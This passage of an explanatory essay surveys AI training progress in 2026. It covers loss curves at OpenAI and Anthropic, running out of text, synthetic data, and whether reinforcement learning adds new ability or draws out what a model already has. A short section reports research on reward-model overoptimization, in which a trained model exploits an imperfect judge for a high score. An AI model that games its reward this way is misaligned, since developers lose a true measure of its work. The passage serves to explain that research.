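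One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its research continued and its computing power grew. Around March 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that a model code-named Spud brought together two years of research. If OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems by then, it could have applied all the accumulated improvements and then used its idle computing power. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. That is enough time for one of the largest runs, which outsiders usually estimate take three or four months.

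Another detail in the loss figures fits this explanation. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in Don't Worry About the Vase that GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so OpenAI started its rapid improvement from a level it had already reached a year earlier with a larger, more expensive model. If the explanation is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

AI-assisted research would support the opposite forecast, because better models would keep speeding up work on their successors. Outsiders have little evidence with which to test this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential company material, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence.

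*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (pseudonymous, begun in 2024) questions whether AI assistance caused Anthropic's recent speed-up. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speed-up, so a delayed switch to large-scale reasoning training could explain Anthropic's. But this argument is about finished models, and a base model's loss doesn't depend on reasoning training.

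Pachocki thinks fundamental advances in pretraining could arrive in a burst as soon as 2027. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to them. The date suggests he thinks AI-assisted research has yet to have its largest effect. But AI may already have contributed to the 2026 fall, for example by running experiments on data.

### Could the measurement be misleading?

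The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but mentions a change of tokenizer and a small test set as weaknesses.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o used one of about 200,000. A larger vocabulary splits the same text into fewer tokens, so each token carries more information and is harder to predict. Suppose a model's total loss on a file is 910. The loss per token is 0.91 if the file is split into 1,000 tokens and 1.01 if it is split into 900, although the model predicts the file equally well. If OpenAI didn't correct for the change, the chart understates the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and makes the later break look sharper than it was. But this can't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again in a way that lowered the loss per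 token.

The test set is a more serious problem. It comes from OpenAI's own codebase, so the loss measures how well a model predicts one company's programs. A developer could lower that loss by putting more code in the training mix, without improving the model's predictions of novels or medical records. For this reason, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) doesn't use loss to compare models trained on different datasets. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) tests models on 546 domains because a single figure can hide large differences between kinds of text. OpenAI's models may also have written some of the test code, which would make it easier to predict for later models that write in a similar way.

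Neither ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break matching the one in OpenAI's loss, so the break may not be real. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises another explanation, which three METR researchers offered in a research note of 5 December 2026. Models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for instance to reason at length. If that ability improved quickly while the loss was flat, and the loss then began to fall, total progress could have stayed fairly steady. METR presents this only as a hypothesis.

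### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic has since published losses measured on different data, which offer a partial check. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Jared Kaplan, who is now Anthropic's chief science officer, gave losses going back to the first Claude model. These are some of the values:

| Model | Date | Loss on Anthropic's test data |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
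| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Fable 5.2 | September 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

These figures are much lower than OpenAI's, but that says nothing about which company's models are better, because the test data are different.

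Anthropic's loss fell by 0.027 a year from March 2023 to June 2024, by 0.016 a year from June 2024 to April 2026, and by 0.043 a year from April 2026 to the November internal model. This speed-up was much smaller than OpenAI's. Among released models, the loss fell by about 0.031 a year from Mythos Preview in April to Fable 5.2 in September, roughly double the rate before April.

METR found the acceleration less clear at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and attributed some of the difference to OpenAI's unusually flat loss before 2026. That supports gw's explanation, since the company that had stalled for longer would have more to catch up on. Anthropic's loss also reached new lows on a different test set, which makes it less likely that the acceleration is purely an artefact. A backlog of research and computing power is therefore the best explanation for most of OpenAI's sudden change, although its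 test set may exaggerate the size of that change.

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects to limiting development by loss alone, which he sees as the risk in Pachocki's proposal for common limits. Loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. Developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers pay for the finished assistant. A cap on pretraining might push companies towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, which can amplify any flaw in the rewards.

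The second caution also applies to the published curves. 机器之心 lists some ways Kaplan says a developer could raise the measured loss, such as changing how the learning rate declines at the end of training or using a different training objective. Developers also make such changes for ordinary technical reasons, so two models with slightly different losses may be equally good predictors.

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, and many used far less. Training Chinchilla took about 1/170 of that limit. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most recent progress, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run. He still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers also need it for experiments,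 synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

### Better text or better models

The constants in a scaling law hold for one kind of network and one dataset. When developers improve either, the constants change, and a model can reach the same ability with less computation. To measure the two effects separately, Patel and Han took a published model design and a public dataset typical of each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on many combinations of the two. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations; Chinchilla used almost 60,000 times as many. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

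Better data cut the computation needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. In 2019, the typical public dataset held about 9 billion tokens and, like GPT-2's training text, was collected through Reddit links. By 2025, developers could start from scrapes of the whole internet, and some trained a separate classifier to predict which pages would improve a model.

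Patel and Han warn against concluding that architecture research hardly mattered. Much of it made very large runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory, a benefit that a test with small models can't measure. They also think filtering matters less for larger models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. Still, their result suggests that progress in pretraining could slow if developers ran out of ways to improve or enlarge their data.

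### How much text is left

In 2022, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that developers would run out of high-quality text by about 2026. They revised this in *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), partly because carefully filtered web pages had proved as useful as more selective collections. They now estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected developers to use it all up sometime between 2026 and 2032.

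The first year of that range is almost over, and outsiders don't know how close the leading companies are to using up the text, because the companies don't publish how much they use. Alibaba reported using 36 trillion tokens, including synthetic text, for Qwen3 in 2025, equal to about 12% of the estimated stock. Patel and Han mention hundreds of trillions of tokens for the largest models, but only in an analogy.

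How soon the text runs out depends heavily on how many tokens developers use per parameter. With 10²⁶ operations and Chinchilla's ratio of 20, a developer would train a model of about 910 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens, only 6% of the stock. But the largest users of models pay to run them, so developers prefer smaller models trained for longer. Patel and Han say that leading models use up to 100 times Chinchilla's ratio. At that extreme, the same computation would train a model of 91 billion parameters on about 180 trillion tokens, more than half the stock.

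Not all of this text is available to developers. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that within about a year, site owners had barred AI crawlers from more than 28% of the most actively maintained sources in C4, a widely used public dataset. But Epoch's estimate leaves out private messages and documents, some of which companies could license. People also write new text every day, but the supply grows much more slowly than developers can increase their computation, and it is increasingly mixed with AI-generated text.

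### Reading the same text again

The simplest response to a shortage is to train on the same text more than once. The original scaling law assumes that the model sees every token once, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) points out. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues extended it in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) by replacing D with the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful:

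$$D_{\text{eff}} = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes after the first, and R* measures how slowly repeats lose their value. They estimated R* at about 15.4. For a trillion unique tokens, the formula gives:

| Passes over the text | Tokens processed | Equivalent fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
| 4 | 4 trillion | 3.7 trillion |
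| 10 | 10 trillion | 7.8 trillion |
| 40 | 40 trillion | 15.2 trillion |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 16.4 trillion |

Training on the same text four times is nearly as good as training once on four times as much text, but no number of repeats helps more than about 16 times as much text would. Epoch's estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for some repetition, so the full 16-fold gain doesn't apply to it.

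Repeating some text much more often than the rest can hurt a model's performance. Danny Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that repeating 0.1% of the training data 100 times made an 800-million-parameter model perform like one half its size, even though 90% of the tokens it processed were not repeats. A developer who includes the same popular pages many times in a dataset may therefore get less from the rest of the text.

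Researchers have begun to study how to use plentiful computing power when the amount of text is fixed. According to *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a developer can use the extra computation for more passes over the same text, a larger model, or different regularisation (constraints that discourage a network from memorising its training data).

*Pre-Training under Infinite Compute* (2026), by Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford, found that more passes over the same text and more parameters eventually made models worse, because they memorised the text. Much stronger regularisation fixed this. The best setting for weight decay, which keeps weights small, was 30 times the usual one. They then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. They estimated that, with both changes, 200 million tokens could achieve what had previously required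 about five times as many. A single model one-eighth the size of the group, trained to imitate it, kept 83% of the benefit from averaging.

The experiments used very little text by current standards, and nobody has shown publicly that the gain is as large at a thousand or a million times the scale. But they do show that the training method affects how much a model learns from a dataset, so the term B/Dᵇ in the scaling law depends on the method as well as the text.

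### Rewritten and synthetic text

A developer can also have a language model rewrite existing pages. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Pratyush Maini and colleagues had a model paraphrase web documents in several styles, such as an encyclopedia article or a series of questions and answers. Models trained on both the original pages and the paraphrases reached the same quality about three times as fast as models trained on the original pages alone.

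In its 2025 report on the Kimi K2 model, the Chinese company Moonshot compared repeating training text with rewriting it. Models trained ten times on the same knowledge-rich text scored 23.8% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, while those trained once on each of ten rewritings scored 28.9%. Different wordings give the network several ways to recall the same fact, which may also reduce the one-way recall known as the reversal curse.

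Paraphrasing can't add information that neither the page nor the rewriting model contains, such as the result of an unpublished experiment. The rewriting model may also pass on any mistakes it makes to every model that trains on its output.

Training only on the output of earlier models is worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that when each generation of models learned from the previous one's text, rare material gradually disappeared, which they called model collapse. If a word makes up one in a thousand of the words a model produces, a 1,000-word sample has a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained on a sample without it can't learn the word or pass it on. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that the problem largely goes away if developers keep the original human text and add synthetic text to it, which is closer to what they do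 in practice.

Synthetic text is most useful when something other than the model can check it. If a model writes a thousand solutions to a programming problem and 30 pass all the tests, those 30 contain information the model didn't reliably have before, because the tests picked them out. Proof checkers do the same for mathematics. A developer can produce this kind of text in almost unlimited amounts, but it doesn't cover local history or bedside nursing, where no program can tell good text from bad.

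Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, and they consider its value a crucial open question for the future of pretraining. Losses kept falling in 2026, so a shortage of text hasn't stopped progress so far. It's unclear whether synthetic text is the reason, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published what its models trained on.

### How many words a child needs

Children learn language from far less text than any of these models. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on small datasets, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. That is about 130 million tokens. Chinchilla trained on more than 10,000 times as many tokens, and Qwen3 on more than 270,000 times.

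If DeepMind's scaling law held for a dataset as small as 130 million tokens, a model trained on one pass over it would have a loss of about 4, however many parameters it had. That is equivalent to choosing among 50 to 60 equally likely tokens, compared with 7 for Chinchilla. The estimate is rough because DeepMind fitted the law to much larger datasets.

A transformer can learn most of English grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, though it can't learn facts that are missing from that text. In the first BabyLM competition, in 2023, the best entries trained on at most 100 million words and scored higher on the competition's language tests than models trained on trillions. They went over their text many times and learned by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one.

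Comparing word counts is unfair to the models in some ways. A child of 13 can't write software, summarise case law or translate between 50 languages, and learning all of that takes more text. Children also see and touch the things people talk about, and they can ask when they don't understand. They start with a brain that evolution has shaped, although evolution can't have supplied much detailed knowledge. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, less than 1% of the size of Chinchilla's weights, and most of it has nothing to do with the brain.

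Like Sutskever's objection about practice, the gap matters most where examples are scarce. A person can often learn a language that has only a few thousand speakers from a few books or a few months of conversation, while a model trained in the usual way would need more text than exists in that language.

The gap also means that the 300 trillion tokens are a limit only for current training methods. If developers could train equally good models on a tenth of the text, the existing stock would be equivalent to ten times as much text today. Children are evidence that much larger gains in efficiency are possible, though their efficiency may depend on having senses, a human brain and the chance to ask questions as they learn, which a text predictor lacks.

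## What reinforcement learning adds to pretraining

In reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, a model makes its own attempts at a task, and training makes attempts like the rewarded ones more likely. This is closer than pretraining to what children can do when they try out a sentence and see whether anyone understands it.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new ability or draws out ability the base model already has. Pachocki thinks techniques added after pretraining mostly harness the intelligence a model gained during pretraining. If reinforcement learning creates much of the ability, pretraining alone is not the general solution, and Sutton's case for learning from experience is stronger.

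### Training on answers a program can check

Developers of reasoning models rely heavily on problems whose answers software can mark, such as sums with a known result or programs with tests. One common method, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, works like this:

1. The model writes several solutions to one problem, say eight, each with its own chain of thought.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives it a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
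3. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each one. If two of the eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones get 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. (DeepSeek's method also divides by the spread of the rewards.)
4. Training makes every token in the right solutions more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, with a limit on how far one update can go.
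5. The updated model tries more problems, and the cycle repeats.

The reward depends on the final answer, not the chain of thought. If solutions in which the model checks its work are correct more often, training makes checking more common without anyone having to demonstrate it.

If all eight solutions to a problem are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that is right 2% of the time gets at least one right answer in about 15% of groups of eight. If it is right once in 10,000 tries, the share falls to less than 0.1%. Training can therefore only strengthen something the model already does occasionally, which is the main reason to suspect that it brings out ability the model already has.

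### What a base model can do in many tries

To test this suspicion, researchers give the base model many tries at each problem. If the probability of success on one try is p, the probability of at least one success in k tries is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A base model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of solving it at least once in 100 tries. The average pass@k over a test estimates the share of problems a model can solve within k tries.

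Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of ten test problems. After reward training, it solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four.

| Tries per problem | Base model | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 54% |
| 10 | 18% | 60% |
| 100 | 87% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 60% |

The trained model is far better on a single try, but the base model overtakes it after about 46.

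Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this crossover in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The trained versions solved more problems when given one try, but the base models solved more on every mathematics benchmark when given enough tries, usually tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries. The results were similar for programming and for questions about pictures, although the starting models in those comparisons already had some post-training.

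In one training run, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on a single try from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, but lowered the share solved within 256 tries. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Making the trained model's output more random slightly raised the share solved within 256 tries, so a loss of variety explains only part of the fall.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate chains of thought from the much larger DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model no matter how many tries both got. Yue and colleagues conclude that a model can learn new ways of reasoning from a stronger model, but not from current reward training. This leaves open where the stronger model's reasoning came from, because DeepSeek-R1 learned much of its own through reward training.

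### Were the base models guessing?

A right answer doesn't prove sound reasoning, especially after hundreds of tries. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time.

Xumeng Wen and colleagues argued in 2025 that checking only the final answer distorts the comparison between a base model and the same model after reinforcement learning. They counted a problem as solved only if the answer was correct and another model judged the chain of thought correct too. By that measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of its base model on AIME problems, even when both models had many tries.

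But guessing can't explain the whole crossover. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest questions the models had solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 such questions. The pattern was the same for programs, which are very hard to guess because they have to pass every test.

Another concern is that most of the base models came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which may have memorised test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave one of these models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used test. The model completed the rest word for word more than half the time, but never did so on a newer test. A base model that has seen a problem and its solution may well reproduce the solution in 100 tries, which would make its ability before reinforcement learning look greater than it was.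 Still, the one Llama model in the study by Yue and colleagues showed the same crossover.

The Qwen models also provide some of the best evidence that rewards can draw out existing behaviour. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random. Its MATH-500 score rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 when it was rewarded for correct answers. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had most of that ability. Training had made it more likely to reason in the style of a computer program, which worked well for this model. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models.

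### Longer training and harder problems

Yue and colleagues left open whether a much larger training run would take a model beyond what its base model could do. In *ProRL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They periodically reset the reference copy that limits how far the model can drift, so the model could keep changing. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the starting model had failed on every try.

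ProRL's gains were largest where the starting model was weak. On some mathematics tests where the starting model was already good, the trained model solved fewer problems than it did when both were given many tries, as Yue and colleagues had reported. The starting model had also been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, so the experiment doesn't show what rewards can add to pretraining alone. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) later examined several reward-trained models, including ProRL's, and found that they generally lost access to more correct answers than they gained.

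In an experiment by Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025), reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills it already had. The researchers invented functions that rearrange strings of letters and taught the model each one separately, then rewarded it for applying two in a row. The model learned to do this and could also handle longer chains than it had practised. Training on correct worked examples of the same problems, without rewards, didn't have the same effect.

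Charlie Zhang and colleagues got a more precise answer later that year by pretraining small models on artificial problems, which let them control what each model had seen. Reinforcement learning increased the share of problems the models could solve within 128 tries only when the practice problems were difficult for them but not out of reach. The models could also apply a skill in a different kind of setting, but only if pretraining had included at least a little of that setting. This helps explain the conflicting results, because training on problems that are too easy makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, and it can't learn from problems that are impossible for it.

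Developers can make a hard problem learnable by giving the model easier versions first. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model has a 50% chance of getting each one right. It will complete the solution about once in 1,000 tries. If the developer supplies the first nine steps, the model succeeds half the time and is rewarded often. The developer can then supply eight steps, then seven, and so on. Mohammad Hossein Amani and colleagues used this approach in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), and their models solved problems that ordinary reward training could not teach. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that such a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning ability beyond that of its base model. The supplied steps are extra information, though, so the model doesn't discover the whole solution by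 itself.

Even if rewards only made a model more reliable at single problems, that could give it the ability to do longer jobs. Suppose a job consists of 20 problems in a row and nobody can check the work until the end. A base model that solves each problem 2% of the time would need about 10³⁴ tries to finish the job once, while a model trained to solve each one 90% of the time would finish on 12% of its tries. The base model has every skill the job needs as measured by pass@k, but in practice it would never finish. Reliability also matters for a single question, because 100 answers, two of them right, are not much use to someone who can't tell which two.

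Almost all these experiments used small models from 2025. The leading companies don't release their base models, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on the systems that matter most.

### Different scores at the same loss

In OpenAI's figures, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, so outsiders can compare finished models whose base models predict text about equally well. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the capability scores that Kaplan set against those losses. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the last column gives Epoch AI's public scores.

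| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of the index | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 138 |

Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on its scale. The 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 are slightly more than the gap between those two models, which were released 14 months apart. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the best base model of the four but scored well below o3, so a limit on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

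Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, and Faisal gives their scores as 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss sets a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound.

DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model as V3. Epoch AI scores V3 at 133 and R1 at 140. An updated V3, which used the same base and wasn't a reasoning model, scored 137, and an updated R1 scored 142. Post-training therefore accounts for a range of about nine points, although these scores don't separate the effects of rewards, imitation and longer answers.

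Ivanov estimated the same effect as a trend across open-weight models. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open frontier, with an interval from 35% to 75%. The estimate hardly changed when he measured perplexity on web pages or other text instead of code, which partly addresses the concern that OpenAI's test measures only code. It changed more when he used models from a single laboratory, but 52% was still within the margin of error of each alternative estimate.

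He is most doubtful that the result would apply to closed models if, in the future, developers cap perplexity and put all their effort into post-training. The estimate may also be too high. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them harder for benchmarks, which would raise scores at a fixed perplexity without improving performance on real work as much.

### Making use of more tokens

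A reasoning model usually writes far more than GPT-4o before it answers. The three METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use extra tokens, which could help explain the gap in scores. As Techkoll explains, Epoch's index and METR's both let models use output tokens flexibly, so getting better at using them could raise a model's scores even if the base model's loss barely changed.

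A model that loses track of its argument after a page gains little from generating more tokens, while one that notices a mistake and tries another approach can keep improving its answer for much longer. Written steps also let a transformer solve problems that it can't solve in one pass, so a model that learns to use them well can solve more problems. The base model may already correct itself and try again occasionally, because its training text includes people's written corrections and second attempts. Reinforcement learning could still be what makes it do so at the right time over tens of thousands of tokens.

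METR's note is an unfinished research update that received less review than METR's reports do. A direct test would compare base models and trained models that have the same loss, giving both the same number of tokens and measuring how fast each improves as that number grows.

### Faster progress since 2024

Progress sped up around the time reward training arrived, which suggests that its contribution wasn't small. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. It also found that growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task that models can complete half the time, sped up by 40% in October 2024.

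The simplest explanation does not fit the first date well, because that date is five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Fitted break points are imprecise, and Epoch warns that its estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. But given the gap, other causes remain possible.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well they predicted the performance of later models. On three of its four measures, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best overall. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. By mid-2026, Epoch AI put the rates at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest.

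This doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either, because developers increased reward training, had models write out their reasoning and used more computation on each answer, all within a few months. The line for non-reasoning models also ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, after which the leading companies put most of their effort elsewhere, so we don't know how fast it would have risen with the same effort.

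The fourth measure is WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems with five attempts and no outside tools. Progress on WeirdML did not accelerate. Epoch suggests this is because developers hadn't aimed their reward training at such conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it might have missed an acceleration. The three measures that did accelerate consist largely of mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, so Epoch cautions that the acceleration may be less general than its headline figures suggest.

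### Ng: breadth built one piece at a time

Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, thinks people overestimate how general the whole training process is. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, he argues that the first language models easily gained broad abilities because the public web covers so many subjects. Once developers had used nearly all of it, improving the models took much more work. To improve a model at a particular programming language or a niche in finance, researchers may have to find or generate relevant data, clean it, remove duplicates and paraphrase it. To teach it to use a web browser, they may have to build many simulated environments, known as RL gyms, where it can repeatedly practise a narrow set of tasks.

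Ng says that people can generalise to a much wider range of tasks than models can, with far less reading and practice. He suspects that people learn continuously from feedback, represent images and sounds better than models do, and have other advantages nobody understands yet. He still expects piecemeal work, together with models' limited generalisation, to keep producing rapid improvement for many years.

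Suppose an office has 500 kinds of task. If each kind needs its own training environment, developers must build 500 of them and start again when the work changes. But if training on 20 kinds also improves performance on the other 480, the piecemeal method produces something general. How strong Ng's argument is therefore depends on how far the gains from training on one kind of task spread to others.

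### How far the gains spread

Training a model on mathematics can improve its programming. NVIDIA's *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) rewarded models only for solving mathematics problems, and their scores on the programming test LiveCodeBench rose by 6.8 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 5.8 points for a 14-billion-parameter one. Further reward training on programming alone then did little or no harm to their mathematics. Both subjects require careful steps and checking, so this is transfer between fairly similar skills.

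In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues tested more distant subjects, using 92,000 checkable problems they had assembled in mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and table reading. Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose easily when the model was trained on other subjects. Improving at logic, simulation or table reading generally required training on that subject. The researchers point out that these three subjects are rarer in pretraining text than the others.

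That pattern partly supports each side of the dispute. Practice in one subject seems to draw out ability the model already had in another, if pretraining covered that other subject well. Otherwise the model needs practice in the subject itself, much as Ng describes. So a developer who wants a model to do an unusual job can't count on mathematics training to prepare it.

The training method also affects whether gains in one area carry over to others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics failed to transfer the gain to other areas. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics, once with reinforcement learning and once by having it imitate worked solutions. Reinforcement learning tended to preserve or improve the model's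 other abilities, while imitation often damaged them. One likely reason is that a model practising on its own solutions stays close to its usual way of writing, whereas imitation trains it to write like someone else.

### Work that no program can mark

An essay or a piece of advice can't be checked against a correct answer, as a mathematics problem can. The effect of this difference was visible early on in OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. According to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, people preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for programming, data analysis and mathematics, but preferred GPT-4o for personal writing.

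The older solution is to train a second network to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and to use its score as the reward. In 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT showed how much this could change a model, although its training also included imitating good answers. People preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smaller model surely didn't know more than GPT-3 but was better at doing what people asked, so the improvement came almost entirely from drawing out abilities the model already had.

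More recent methods make the judgement more detailed. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues gave a judging model a checklist for each question. For a medical question, the checklist might include asking about other medicines and naming the symptoms that need urgent care. On a test of health conversations, models trained this way scored more than 25% higher than models trained on a single overall rating. Someone still has to produce a good checklist, so some of the work Ng describes remains.

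Another approach needs only a good reference answer. The model writes a chain of thought, and its reward is higher the more probability it then gives to the reference answer. *RLPR* (2025) used this method to improve Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on general questions as well as mathematics, though the tests still had definite answers. The reward is nearly the same quantity as the pretraining loss, so this method trains the model to write reasoning that improves its predictions.

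All these substitutes can reward the wrong thing. Leo Gao and colleagues demonstrated this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward network as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller networks to copy it. When they optimised a model for a copy's score, that score kept rising, but the original's score rose at first and then fell, because the model had found answers that only the copy scored highly. A developer who rewards essays with an imperfect judge therefore has to stop training early or keep improving the judge, which limits how much a model can train on writing compared with mathematics.

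## Whether these systems solve problems unlike their training data

Reward training helps most on tasks that resemble the ones a model has practised, so a high score may reflect the practice. To see what a model can do beyond it, researchers need problems that are new to the model, and a problem can be new in several ways:

- Its numbers or words are new but the method is familiar, as in almost any long multiplication.
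- It needs familiar steps in an unfamiliar combination.
- It follows a rule that the solver has to work out by observation.
- Nobody has solved it, so no text contains the answer.
- Solving it takes a concept that nobody has had yet.

Language models have handled problems with new numbers and words for years, though they sometimes make mistakes in long calculations. The ARC-AGI puzzles test whether a system can find an unfamiliar rule, and open problems in mathematics test whether it can find an answer that isn't written anywhere. Nobody has a good test of whether a system can come up with new concepts.

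### A different rule in every puzzle

Chollet published the first version, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. In one puzzle, the grids are black with scattered green cells. Wherever green cells enclose a black area, that area turns yellow. Green cells that touch only at their corners still form a closed outline, but if the outline has a gap, the area inside stays black. The solver has to infer these rules from the examples and get every cell of the new grid right.

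The puzzles require no knowledge beyond what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as objects, counting and symmetry, so facts from the web help little. GPT-3 solved none of them, and four years later GPT-4o solved about 5%. OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with about 170 times as much computation.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that combine several rules or define their own symbols. For example, a key in one corner might show that shapes with one hole become red and shapes with two holes become blue. People with no training can solve all of these puzzles, but the best entry in that year's competition solved only 24%. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* observed that a chart of GPT models' scores on ARC-AGI-2 "would mostly just be a flat line".

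Scores later rose. In December 2025 the startup Poetiq reached 75% on the public puzzles by running GPT-5.2 inside its own software, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). The table gives the best scores as of 20 November 2026 from *Results*, a list kept by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

| Version | What the solver must do | An early score | Best in November 2026 |
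|---|---|---|---|
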